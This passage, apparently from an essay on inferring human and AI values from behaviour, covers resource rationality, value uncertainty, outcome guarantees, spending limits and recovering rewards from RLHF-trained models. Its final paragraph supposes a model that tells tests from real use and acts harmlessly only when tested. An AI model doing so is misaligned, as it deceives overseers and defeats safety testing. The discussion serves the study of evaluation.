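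The best answer is to treat choices as evidence about values, not as their definition, much as a doctor treats symptoms as evidence of an illness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting this evidence with a model of *resource rationality*, in which people make good use of limited time and attention. Under this model, a resident who buys ready meals after late shifts and cooks on Sundays may value cooking even on the nights they don't cook. Considered choices count for more than hurried ones. Assuming resource rationality might also exclude perverse explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows and that simplicity can't rule out, such as that people always do what they like least. An observer could also estimate what the resident would prefer if they were better informed.

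Edelman and colleagues reply that the data don't settle what counts as being well informed or which pressures distort a choice, so somebody still has to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, saying that when a well-informed person's values change, neither the old values nor the new are more rational. Skalse and Abate add that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

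The answer therefore works best where people agree on what distorts a choice and are willing to trade off one good against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give grocery shopping and travel planning as examples. The answer works badly for deciding how much of one's life to spend working.

Edelman and colleagues would replace preferences with "thick" models of value, which also represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow agreed standards for good assistance instead of maximising anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such standards can have the same irresolvable conflicts.

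### Aims that may survive

An assistant that stays uncertain about a person's objective can be useful without a guarantee that it has found the right one. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a box of old letters is rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 1, and a 10% chance that the resident treasures them, in which case throwing them out is worth −50. If it acts on the more likely objective, it throws them out, which is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 on average. Leaving the box alone is worth 0. If the interruption is worth −0.2, asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average.

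This works only if the assistant has considered that the letters might matter and somebody is there to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if the average of its remaining guesses were true.

Asking also has limits. Kanwal and Tran point out that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, so the wording of a question can affect the answer. When the choice is hard, the resident may not have an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would then provide information and leave the decision to the person, without pretending to know which option is better.

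Another aim is to guarantee something about outcomes, which ParetoUD does by requiring that the assistant's policy be no worse than inaction under any possible taste. In the takeaway example, this rules out every action, but only because the two tastes conflict over the only thing the assistant can do. If it could also tidy the kitchen, worth 0.5 an evening under both tastes, it could help by tidying for ten evenings, for a total value of 5.

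But the guarantee covers only the total. The assistant could add two takeaways that each score −2 under the cooking taste, and the total under that taste would still be 1. The guarantee also requires a complete list of possible tastes.

A spending limit doesn't need such a list. If the assistant can't spend more than €50 a week without approval, it stays within that sum whatever the resident values, provided its makers control its access to money. Similarly, a robot that stays out of a person's reachable set needs to know what the person can do, but not what they want. Such limits prevent only the harms that somebody thought of, so a spending cap won't stop an assistant from filling the calendar with dull company. But the resident can understand and change a limit like this, which is harder with a reward function with thousands of parameters.

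### When the observed agent is an AI system

The same questions arise when people try to infer what a language model is pursuing from what it writes. In one respect, the inference is easier than with people, because an observer with access to the model can read off the exact probability of every answer. RLHF usually rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty. For two answers to the same question, it follows that

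r(y₁) − r(y₂) = τ [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

where π is the trained model. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, and τ is 0.1, the rewards differ by about 0.14. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this relation to train models without a separate reward model. But real training may stop short of the optimum. The formula also gives the reward that would explain how the answers changed, which need not be an aim that the model pursues in other situations.

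Testing a model raises a difficulty that doesn't arise with the reaching hand. If 3,000 test conversations contain no harmful answer, an observer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations would contain one, as long as the tests are a random sample of the conversations people will have. But a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could follow one policy in tests and another in use. The test data would then fit a harmless objective and a harmful one equally well, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which one the model has. Observers would need records from real use, or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.
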